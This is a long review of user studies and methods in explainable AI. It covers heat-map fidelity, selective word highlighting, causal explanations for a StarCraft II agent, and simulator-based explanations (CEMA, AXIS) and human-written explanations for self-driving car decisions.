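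When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 correctly described peaks and valleys. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 described the pattern correctly, nine described the wrong one, and two described none. The last 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to put them into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heat map, not the curve underneath.

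Participants in the 70% fidelity group could barely predict the AI, yet 40% of them agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 59% at 100% fidelity. Participants' ratings correlated with their accuracy at 100% fidelity (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question) but mostly not at lower levels. Even at 100%, the correlation appeared mainly among people who predicted well. If this exploratory result holds up, ratings are least informative about people who have failed to understand.

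The design has limitations. The study used a simulated model that always followed the rule, so an explanation that was right about the AI was also right about the data. Real models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake might confuse people or alert them to it. The only errors in the heat maps were shifts to one side, whereas a real method might highlight several wrong places or miss the right one. The task was also deliberately abstract, so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. And since everyone saw a heat map, we can't tell whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help.

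### Comparing real methods

Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 people to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. For everyday photographs, people were right 72.6% of the time with heat maps from Grad-CAM and 72.4% with no explanation. They did about as well, at 72.1%, with heat maps that highlighted the most eye-catching object and were made without using the network. They did better, at 76.1%, when shown three similar training images.

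The researchers then checked whether people did better when a heat map scored well on location tests. For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22. They were close to zero for another method, and for both methods on photographs of dog breeds. People often judged the label correctly even when the heat map missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves. The analysis used only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes" and a heat map could help only by making people more likely to agree with the label.

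Colin and colleagues used a task more like the one with the curves. Over three sessions, participants studied 15 images with the network's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. After each session they predicted the network's answers for seven new images, this time without heat maps. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and tested six methods on three problems:

- **Huskies and wolves:** in the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without heat maps.
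- **Two families of leaves:** several methods helped, but by less. The best result in the last session was 86.3%, compared with 78.6% without heat maps.
- **Two species of fox:** no method helped significantly.

Fidelity, measured with a deletion test, didn't predict which methods helped, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show people where to look without showing them what to look for. Someone who sees a highlighted ear can't tell whether the network is using its pointed shape or its narrowness. They found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike, as they do for foxes. With only three problems, this explanation is tentative, but it could also explain why so many people failed with fully faithful heat maps of the curves.

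Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three methods of making saliency maps in an experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. One task was to estimate an image classifier's accuracy. Grad-CAM improved people's performance most, but Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, had the best computed scores. People trusted the methods equally and were equally satisfied with them. Some computed scores were related to people's understanding, but often in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

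None of these three studies can isolate the effect of fidelity, because the methods also differ in appearance. Grad-CAM colours broad regions, LIME cuts out separate sections, and Guided Backpropagation traces fine lines. If Grad-CAM helps people most, that may be because it is easier to read. Baer and colleagues add that the methods' fidelity scores were often close together, and that people can make up for a bad explanation of a photograph by looking at the photograph themselves. They also cite three experiments that varied correctness directly, but those compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. The experiments also measured how well people did the task with the AI's help, not whether they understood the AI.

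Despite the weak correlations, a large loss of fidelity probably does harm. But the differences in fidelity between popular methods probably matter less than how readable their heat maps are and whether knowing which parts of the image mattered helps answer the question.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found that heat maps sometimes improved people's performance, but that it was "quite common" for them to have no effect or to make it worse. Other types of explanation usually helped more. Heat maps helped less often when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI, which fits the difference between Nguyen and colleagues' results and those of the huskies and wolves experiment. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers haven't agreed on what question a heat map should answer, which makes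 it hard to evaluate one.

### Predicting an AI and working with one

Forward simulation is also an imperfect test, because few people use an AI in order to predict its decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared this kind of test with a more realistic task. They showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

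In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this explanation when predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
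| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred this explanation when deciding | 37% | 63% |

People preferred the similar meals in the prediction task, but when they made their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. The similar meals were still better at helping them notice the AI's mistakes, an advantage that did not show up in the prediction task.

Buçinca and colleagues think effort is the reason. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI from it, but they can make a decision by just accepting the AI's recommendation. Checking a list of ingredients takes more thought than comparing pictures, so people may have skipped it and trusted the AI. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while they made the same decisions, and 8 preferred the similar meals. Talking may have made them more attentive, but 11 people are too few to be sure.

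Overall accuracy was similar for both explanations in each task, and the difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, which is when a good explanation matters most. Baer and colleagues cite this experiment and defend forward simulation as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation that doesn't help people predict an AI in a simple setting is unlikely to help them in practice. That is reasonable, as long as nobody treats passing the test as proof that the explanation will be useful.

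### Showing people the words they find relevant

If people ignore explanations that take effort, shorter ones might help. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried this with a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The study used LIME, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to highlight the ten most important words. Many of these, such as "this" and "to", had influenced the model but mean nothing to a reader.

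The researchers asked people which words were relevant in a small sample of reviews. They used the answers to train a second, simpler model to predict which words people would consider relevant in other reviews. In the selective version of each explanation, the relevant words kept their colours and the rest turned grey.

Participants judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. In the first experiment, with 118 people, those who got selective explanations had chosen the relevant words themselves. They felt they understood the AI better, but their judgements were no more accurate. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews, and two caused a large share of the mistakes.

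The second experiment, with 161 people, used the majority opinion of earlier participants instead. When each person saw a random selection of reviews, selective explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8% and reduced how often people went along with the AI's mistakes from 44.4% to 31.5%. Selective explanations again brought no improvement with the original 20 reviews, so the benefit depends on which reviews people see.

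Selection seems to work by hiding some of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, 43.5% of the highlighted words in the selective explanations supported the correct answer, compared with 35.9% in the full explanations. The improvement therefore came at least partly from what other people knew about film reviews, and participants may have judged the reviews better without understanding the AI any better. Lai and colleagues measured understanding only by asking people how well they understood. They didn't test whether people could predict the AI's output, and someone who ignored the grey words might predict it less accurately, because those words affected it.

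Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension with fidelity, which is why they turned the words grey instead of removing the highlighting. Even so, selection makes it easy to overlook evidence that a model is working badly. With the X-ray model that relied on a hospital's stamp, a panel of radiologists would call the stamp irrelevant, and it would turn grey. For debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest emphasising whatever people find surprising instead. That would put the stamp in colour, but they haven't tested this version.

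## Generating explanations for a game-playing agent and a self-driving car

A heat map explains one output for one input, but a game-playing agent or a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions. The reason for a decision is often what it makes possible later. For example, a player builds a supply depot so it can train more soldiers, and a car changes lanes to arrive sooner. Researchers have looked for such reasons mainly by drawing a causal graph of a game and by replaying traffic in a simulator.

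### A causal graph of StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) generated explanations for an agent that had learned to play StarCraft II by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Players build bases, train armies and try to destroy each other. The researchers used a simplified version of the game with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack.

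The researchers drew a causal graph of the game by hand. Its nine variables include the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. The graph is a structural causal model in which each arrow is also assigned an action and has an effect only when the agent takes that action. For example, depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only if the agent trains soldiers. They call this an action influence model.

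The arrows show what affects what, but not by how much. To learn the amounts, the computer stores the situation, action, reward and new situation at every step of the agent's training. If the agent built a depot, the computer uses that step to adjust only the equation for depots. The equations can be straight lines, decision trees or small neural networks.

To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the end of the graph, where the variables stand for the agent's goals. More depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. If a chain is long, the program keeps only the action's first effect, the variables just before the goals, and the goals. Madumal and colleagues based this rule on psychological research in which people treated the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. The depot chain is so short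 that the program drops nothing.

To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program compares the agent's situation with one in which barracks would have been the better choice, and mentions only what differs. In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and 22 soldiers. The other situation is the same except that it has three depots. The program therefore answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The answer leaves out the numbers, so a player doesn't learn that having three depots would have led the agent to build barracks.

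### What the equations leave out

Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. Each equation predicts a new value for its variable, and the program picks the action whose variable is furthest from its predicted value. This assumes that a good agent acts where it can make the most difference. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 86% in a simple pole-balancing game. They were right only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, because the model can't accurately handle actions that vary continuously, as the robot's movements do.

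These figures limit how faithful the explanations can be. If the equations predict the wrong action 43% of the time, the program will often have to explain an action that they did not predict.

A more basic limit is that the equations describe what actions do to the game, not how the agent's network chooses between them. Suppose one agent builds depots because they lead to larger armies, and another has learned to build one whenever it has 12 workers. If both build a depot in the same situation, the program gives the same explanation for both. The 94.7% shows that the StarCraft agent usually behaves as if it had the goals in the graph, but not that those goals drive its choices.

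### Predicting the StarCraft agent

Madumal and colleagues tested the answers on 120 people, with 30 in each of four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the agent playing. The first group received no explanations. The second group read which variables an action was likely to increase. The third group could ask "why" and "why not" questions and saw the causal answers with the relevant part of the graph. The fourth group did the same with a more detailed graph that broke actions into smaller steps.

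Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They got two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong prediction, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
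| None | 8.53 | 53% |

The causal group did significantly better than the group with no explanations and the group that read about relevant variables. The group that read the detailed version didn't differ significantly from any other group. The benefit of the causal explanations was larger than in most of the experiments with loans, drinkers and houses, and it was measured with a test of forward simulation.

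Participants rated the causal explanations significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of variables. Although they had learned something, they didn't report understanding the agent significantly better, and trust didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

However, participants may have learned about the game rather than the agent. Someone who knows that soldiers require depots and barracks can predict what any competent player will do next. Four of the eight clips involved causal chains that participants had already seen, with different numbers, and the other four required them to combine chains. Participants did only slightly worse on the new combinations, which suggests that they understood how the chains connected. But no group received a short lesson on the rules of StarCraft II instead of explanations of the agent, and such a lesson might have worked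 as well.

### Why a fixed graph is hard to use in traffic

A person has to draw the causal graph before the program can generate explanations. Madumal and colleagues list this as a weakness, though they point out that the direction of an effect is much easier to specify than its size, and that researchers can test the arrows against data. If the person leaves out an arrow, the program's explanations will never include that cause, however much it matters.

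Nine variables are manageable for a game in which the same few things always affect each other. In traffic, the cars that matter can change within seconds. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a graph covering all the possible influences could become too large to compute or understand, and that researchers would have to keep redrawing it. Their method, CEMA, replaces the graph with a simulator. It decides which causes to mention using a psychological theory of how people choose them.

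### How people pick one cause out of many

A forest fire started by lightning also needs oxygen, but people say the lightning caused it. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and pick the cause that has the strongest effect on the outcome across these alternatives. In simple cases, this is the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome.

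In one example game, Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box has one green ball and nine black ones, and the second has four blue balls and six black ones. She needs both the green ball and a blue one to win, and she draws both. Most people would say she won because of the green ball.

According to the theory, people imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what happened. For each ball, they keep the actual result with probability *s* and otherwise imagine a fresh draw:

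P(green in an imagined round) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1

If *s* is 0.5, Alice draws green in 55% of the imagined rounds and blue in 70%. Under the rules of the game, winning then has a correlation of 0.72 with drawing green and 0.52 with drawing blue, so the green ball counts as more of a cause.

If either colour were enough to win, the order would reverse, with correlations of 0.44 for green and 0.60 for blue. People's judgements reversed in the same way in earlier experiments that Quillien and Lucas reanalysed. Participants favoured the less likely event when the outcome required both events, and the more likely one when either was enough.

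The theory also fitted the results of Zultan and colleagues' experiments on blame within a team, slightly better than a model that combines the responsibility formula with how important each member seemed beforehand. A rival theory based on whether a cause was necessary and sufficient fitted the old data well too, so Quillien and Lucas ran four new experiments, and the results favoured their theory. However, *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports that a newer model did as well as the leading ones when people judged a realistic situation with both immediate and more distant causes.

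The theory describes which true causes people mention when they already know how a situation works, so an algorithm that follows it should produce plausible explanations. Their fidelity depends on how the algorithm simulates the alternatives.

### Replaying a lane change

Suppose a self-driving car moves to the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA works out an answer in these steps:

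1. Roll back time to just before the lane change. To find mechanistic causes, go back further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that the events leading up to the lane change can also vary.
2. Simulate *K* possible worlds from that moment. The other cars' destinations and paths vary, and the car's own planning software decides how it responds.
3. Mark each world 1 if the car changes lanes and 0 if it doesn't. Record the quantities that the planner cares about, such as travel time, collisions and sharp acceleration.
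4. For a teleological explanation, compare the average of each quantity in the worlds with a lane change and the worlds without one. The quantity that differs most is the purpose.
5. For a mechanistic explanation, describe what every other car does with yes-or-no features, such as "slows down" or "is slower than us". Train a classifier to predict the lane change from these features, and rank them by how much they contribute.
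6. Turn the highest-ranked causes into an English sentence with a program that follows fixed rules of grammar.

In an invented example with 100 worlds, the results might look like this:

| | Lane change | No lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows down | 50 worlds | 10 worlds |
| Car ahead does not slow down | 10 worlds | 30 worlds |
| Average time to the goal | 20 seconds | 26 seconds |

The correlation between the car ahead slowing and the lane change is

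(50 × 30 − 10 × 10) / √(60 × 40 × 60 × 40) = 1,400 / 2,400 ≈ 0.58.

If nothing else correlates as strongly with the lane change, the mechanistic explanation is that the car ahead was slowing down. The teleological explanation is that changing lanes shortens the journey by six seconds on average.

CEMA uses a logistic regression classifier, which fits weights for all the features at once, instead of computing this correlation itself. In the example, the odds of a lane change are 5 to 1 when the car ahead slows and 1 to 3 when it doesn't. If slowing were the only feature, its weight would be the logarithm of the ratio between these odds, ln 15, or about 2.7. But if the car ahead also turned right in exactly the same 60 worlds, the two features' effects couldn't be separated, and the regression would probably split the weight between them, making each look less important than it is.

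### Correlation inside a simulator

Quillien and Lucas define a cause's strength by what would happen if somebody intervened on it. This strength equals the correlation between the cause and the outcome only when nothing influences both, and in traffic something easily can. For example, if a lorry brakes further up the road, it might make the car ahead slow down and also make our car change lanes. The slowing car would then correlate with the lane change without causing it. Such cases may have been rare in CEMA's tests, because the simulator samples a path for each of the other cars from predictions made beforehand. They would be harder to avoid in a simulator where all the cars react to each other.

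The comparison of travel times has a similar problem. Gyevnar and colleagues borrow it from randomised trials, but the car doesn't choose its lane at random. Suppose that in the invented example the journey takes 44 seconds if the car stays behind one that slows down, and 20 seconds otherwise. These times give the same averages as the table. If the car had to stay in its lane in all 100 worlds, the average journey would take 34.4 seconds, so changing lanes saves 14.4 seconds on average rather than six. The comparison understates the benefit because the car has already changed lanes in most of the worlds where staying would have been slow.

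Here the error affects only the size of the benefit, and the passenger would hear the same sentence. In other cases the error might put the wrong purpose first. The order of the purposes also depends on how the designers scale the quantities, since there is no obvious way to compare six seconds with a small amount of extra acceleration.

Even so, CEMA's explanations are more likely to be faithful than the StarCraft graph's. The car's real planner makes the decision in each simulated world, so if it changed lanes whether or not the car ahead slowed down, the simulations would show that. Researchers could also fix the problem with correlation by forcing the car ahead to slow down in the simulator and seeing what happens.

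### Four scenes and twenty cars

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA with 100 simulated worlds on each of four driving scenes: the lane change, a turn at a junction, a roundabout, and a merge into a queue of waiting cars, where another driver stops to leave a gap. The causes CEMA selected agreed with existing expert explanations of all four scenes. The experts had designed the planner, so they were well placed to know how it worked. But Stefano Albrecht, who led the planner's design, also co-wrote the CEMA paper, and the test covered only four scenes.

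The researchers then added irrelevant traffic to the lane-change scene. With 20 vehicles, CEMA had 180 features to choose from, most of which had no effect on the car, but it still ranked the original causes highest. It also picked the right causes when the researchers used far fewer than 100 worlds and when they made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour much less certain.

CEMA can also answer follow-up questions. After learning that the lane change will save time, the passenger can ask why, and CEMA answers, "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us." However, the researchers translated each question by hand into a precise description of the action and its timing, so CEMA didn't have to resolve the ambiguity of ordinary speech.

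### What 200 people thought of the sentences

To test the explanations on people, Gyevnar and colleagues mixed five of CEMA's sentences for each scene with the 25 best that people had written in an earlier survey. Two hundred Americans each watched videos of two scenes and rated ten sentences per scene from 1 to 5 on how well they explained what the car did. Half of them saw CEMA's sentences in bold and knew that the car had generated them.

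The researchers' statistical model gives these average ratings for people with no experience of self-driving technology:

| | CEMA's sentences | Human sentences |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's sentences marked | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| CEMA's sentences not marked | 3.09 | 3.10 |

Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that CEMA's sentences did at least as well as the human ones overall, and significantly better when they weren't marked. The first conclusion seems right, since the overall difference was small and not statistically significant. The second conflicts with the estimates in their appendix, where CEMA's unmarked sentences scored almost the same as the human ones. The significant difference of 0.22 is between CEMA's marked and unmarked sentences. People seem to have liked CEMA's sentences slightly more when they knew the car had produced them.

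Individual sentences differed much more, with average ratings in the lane-change scene ranging from 1.8 to 4.1. Matching the average human sentence is still an achievement for a program that fills in grammatical templates, especially since the researchers had kept only high-quality human sentences.

The study also measured trust, with nine statements such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car". Half of the participants rated these statements before seeing explanations and the other half afterwards. The second group's ratings were 0.11 points higher on the five-point scale. Gyevnar and colleagues report this as a positive effect of CEMA's explanations, but everyone had read a mixture of CEMA's sentences and human ones, so either could have led to the higher ratings.

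The increase may also be due to chance. The analysis treated each person's nine ratings as independent, although someone who feels safe in a self-driving car will probably also call it reliable. This makes a small difference look more certain than it is. People who rated CEMA's sentences highly trusted self-driving cars more, but this could be because people who already trust the cars rate the sentences more highly.

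Ratings and trust do not measure understanding. The score for the statement that self-driving cars' decisions are predictable rose the most, from 3.10 to 3.33, but the participants were never asked to predict a decision.

More trust isn't always better, either. Some participants said they wanted the car to drive more cautiously, and a convincing explanation of a risky manoeuvre might wrongly reassure them. In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar (2024) accepts that CEMA still needs to match people's trust to what the car can do, and plans to use language models for this.

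### Letting a language model question the simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, describe a successor called AXIS, in which a language model chooses what to simulate. Given a record of the traffic and a question, the model can add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves, or look up what one was doing at a given time. The simulator runs each change and returns the result as text. After up to ten rounds, the model writes its explanation. For the lane change, one model removed the other car and found that our car then had nothing to avoid.

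Removing a car is an intervention, so AXIS can test whether a slowing car caused the lane change or merely correlated with it. But the language model chooses the experiments and interprets the results, and it can do either badly. One model tended to base its explanation on the latest simulation alone, even when it was irrelevant.

The researchers tried AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenes. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It rated the explanations, compared them with the researchers' own, and used them to predict each car's goal and next action. These are the results for accuracy:

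| Model | Goal, without and with AXIS | Next action, without and with AXIS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% and 73% | 59% and 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% and 73% | 59% and 45% |
| Llama 70B | 45% and 64% | 27% and 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% and 68% | 59% and 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% and 50% | 59% and 50% |

With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the next actions. AXIS therefore seems to help the judge predict goals, but its effect on predicting actions is mixed. The percentages are consistent with 22 questions per model, so the rise from 59% to 73% is only three more correct answers.

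The judge also rated the explanations from all five models as more correct with AXIS, but this comparison favours AXIS because the researchers judged its explanations after every round and reported the best one, while a model working alone had one attempt. Even with this advantage, the judge's preference ratings fell with AXIS for three of the five models. According to Gyevnár and colleagues, the judge often marked an explanation down for omitting exact times and distances, which people might consider unnecessary. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether AXIS helps them. Language models have improved greatly since then, and newer ones might choose better experiments.

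In some driving systems without a separate simulator, a model that processes both images and language reasons in words about what might have happened, then chooses an action. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) tested such models in scenes with explicit causes and found that their counterfactual reasoning did not enable them to identify the factors that mattered. Such text may sound like one of CEMA's explanations, but it is not based on rerunning the scene.

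### Measuring what people can do with an explanation

When researchers test explanations of learning agents on people, they often ask only for opinions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that opinions are useful for learning what people prefer, but can't show that an explanation achieves its purpose. They recommend measuring what people do with it, and describe several ways:

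| Measure | What people do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict what the agent will do next | Shows little about long-term plans |
| Goal | Choose the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train an agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Find a change that would make the agent act differently | The smallest such change is hard to compute |
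| Joint task | Work with the agent towards a shared result | A team can succeed without any explanation |
| Conflict | Work with the agent without getting in its way | Conflicts are hard to measure |

They also suggest timing people's answers, which is easy but gives very noisy results. Each measure restricts what the explanation may contain. Asking people to predict the next action is pointless if the explanation mentions that action, and a counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer to a counterfactual question.

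In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the goal measure to the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They trained four agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

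| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The most successful explanation showed people how the agent had behaved before and let them work out the rest, without stating a cause. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die, since it was the only one with negative rewards. People who saw the heat map did no better than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal.

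People rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the sentence about the next action, but they chose the correct goal nearly twice as often with the video. Those who were "very confident" after reading the sentence were right only 20.8% of the time. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and each person answered only four questions per explanation. Clearer instructions might raise the scores, but wouldn't necessarily help people notice when they had misunderstood.

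An objective measure can also test the wrong thing. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at scenes from Ms. Pac-Man and a decision tree, and worked out which action the tree would choose. The tree is a simplified stand-in for the agent, so a high score would show that people can read the tree, but would show that they can predict the agent only if the two nearly always agree.

Nobody appears to have used any of these measures to test CEMA on people. Asking people for the car's goal wouldn't work, because CEMA's teleological explanations often state it. A better test would tell people why the car changed lanes in one scene, then ask what it would do in another, where the car ahead cuts in but keeps its speed. Someone who understood the explanation should predict that the self-driving car will stay in its lane. The test would also need a comparison group that watched the same video without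 an explanation, since anyone who drives might predict this anyway.

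## How people explain a self-driving car in their own words

CEMA can explain a lane change by its purpose or by the events that led to it. To find out which kind people prefer to give and receive, Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 people write explanations of a car's behaviour and another 382 rate them. The raters liked both kinds about equally, and slightly more than descriptions of what would have made the car act differently. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people think of self-driving cars as agents with goals, and that designers might do well to prioritise explanations by purpose. Other experiments give the first conclusion some support, but the second goes beyond what the ratings show.

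### Fourteen scenes and four instructions

The writers watched short overhead animations of traffic with one blue car. In one scene the blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and in another it waits while a truck squeezes between parked cars. Each writer saw seven of the 14 scenes, learned the blue car's destination in each, and followed four instructions.

The table gives an answer to each instruction for a scene where a building hides a pedestrian crossing. The blue car slows down, turns right and stops for two people. Quality is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

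| Instruction | What writers had to do | Example answer (shortened) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Describe the car's actions | It turned right, waited for someone to pass and drove on | Not rated |
| Teleological | Explain why it took these actions and not others to reach its goal | It did this to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe | 4.8 |
| Mechanistic | Explain how the scene influenced it | Two waiting pedestrians made it stop, and the sharp turn made it slow down | 4.78 |
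| Counterfactual | Describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently | With no pedestrians, it could have sped up at once | 4.33 |

Half of the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

After removing unusable answers such as "I don't know", the researchers published the remaining 1,347 and their ratings as the Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD) dataset. The raters saw only the 986 answers to the last three instructions, because the first hadn't asked for causes. Each rater watched one scene and judged 13 explanations of it, so that at least five people rated each explanation.

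Raters judged whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. Their three answers were so similar that the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. Raters also judged how much each explanation was about the blue car's goals, desires or intentions, which the researchers call perceived teleology. Other questions covered the actions of other road users, the road layout and traffic laws, and the number of causes.

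### Small differences between the instructions

In the researchers' statistical model, the teleological instruction raised quality by 0.09 compared with the counterfactual one, and the mechanistic instruction raised it by 0.10. Both differences were small but statistically significant, even after the model accounted for sentence length and complexity. In the crossing scene, "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06, more than 2.7 points below another answer to the same teleological instruction. How well someone wrote seems to have mattered far more than which instruction they followed. The effects on trust were even smaller, at 0.04 for each instruction, and the teleological effect could easily be due to chance.

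Perceived teleology, or how much an answer seemed to appeal to a goal, was the best predictor of its rated quality. Removing it from the statistical model worsened the fit to the ratings much more than removing the actions of other road users or the road layout. This held for answers to all three instructions, so even a mechanistic answer tended to score higher if it mentioned a goal.

Raters judged that 73% of the 986 answers contained at least two kinds of explanation. One writer said that the car saw the crossing and slowed down, which is a mechanistic explanation, and then stopped so that the pedestrians could cross, which is a teleological one.

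Explanations scored about the same for quality and perceived teleology whether or not their writers had read that the car drove itself, and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1.

### What the ratings can't settle

The researchers confirmed that the teleological instruction led people to write more about the car's goals, but the resulting explanations were no better than those written under the mechanistic instruction. If purpose is what makes an explanation good, they should have been better. Gyevnar and colleagues write at one point that people prefer teleological explanations most, which fits the correlation but not the comparison between instructions. The comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which kind of explanation they asked for.

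The correlation may have a simpler cause. The same person rated both an explanation's quality and how much it was about goals, so someone who liked an explanation may have given it high marks for everything. The number of causes and the mentions of other road users and the road layout also predicted quality, which is consistent with this. Anyone with the dataset could check by predicting each person's quality ratings from other people's ratings of how much the explanations were about goals.

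Earlier research on everyday explanations also suggests that purpose has no special advantage. Psychologists had lay people write and rate thousands of answers to "why" questions, and found that the presence of either functional or mechanistic content best predicted satisfaction. In another experiment, 90 people rated answers to six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Some people saw one of two short answers, and others saw both joined. The joined answers scored higher on all six questions. People may therefore have liked the mixed explanations of the car partly because they contained more reasons.

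The low ratings for counterfactuals are also hard to interpret. The teleological and mechanistic instructions told writers to explain what the car did, but the counterfactual instructions told them to change the scene. They added that the car's new actions did not have to be the best ones, so a writer could follow them without explaining anything. Some writers couldn't think of a change, especially for a scene where the car slows down for a sharp bend. By contrast, in the drink-driving experiments, where people preferred counterfactuals, each sentence named the feature that had decided the case.

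Another kind of counterfactual does give a reason, such as "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians." Gyevnar and colleagues point out that this sentence changes the car's action instead of its surroundings, and so implies a purpose. Their instruction asked for counterfactuals that change the surroundings, but a few people wrote this kind anyway. One suggested that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit someone, and that explanation scored 2.13. A single careless sentence is not enough to judge the format, and a fairer experiment would ask for such counterfactuals directly.

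The comparison between human and machine drivers is also limited, because only the writers read different descriptions of the car. The questions for raters always described it as self-driving, even when the writer had thought a person was driving. The result shows that people wrote about both in much the same way, but not that they would accept explanations that refer to purpose equally readily for both.

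### What people write when nobody specifies the kind of explanation

People were told which kind of explanation to write for all of the rated explanations, so these can't show which kind they would have chosen themselves. The closest evidence in the dataset comes from the 361 descriptions. Gyevnar and colleagues searched them for phrases such as "in order to", "to let" and "wait to", and found at least one in 138 (38%). They take this as a sign that people naturally think in terms of goals even when they are only describing what happened.

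This figure is rough. "Wait to" was by far the most common match, and someone who writes that a car waited for people to cross may mean only that it stood still until they had gone. The search also counted "have to" and "need to", which can express a constraint instead of a goal, and it may have missed purposes expressed in other words. The writers had also just learned the car's destination. Because they could answer the four questions in any order, some may have read the words "to reach its goal" before they wrote their description.

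Experiments that let people choose what kind of explanation to give provide better evidence. In one reported in *Explanation and inference*, people explained features of artifacts and living things after being told how each feature came about and what it was for. Of 126 explanations of artifacts, 102 mentioned a function and 30 a mechanism. For living things, 91 mentioned a function and 61 a mechanism. People favoured functions in both cases, but they were explaining lasting features of things rather than a single decision by a machine.

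Household robots are closer to self-driving cars. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people a picture of one of three robots, ranging from a machine with a gripper to a lifelike woman. Each person wrote how they would expect the robot to explain ten actions, such as suggesting a café. The researchers classified an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a human mental capacity, such as thinking, wanting or perceiving. They found that 64% of explanations were anthropomorphic for the most machine-like robot, 72% for the middle one and 74% for the most lifelike.

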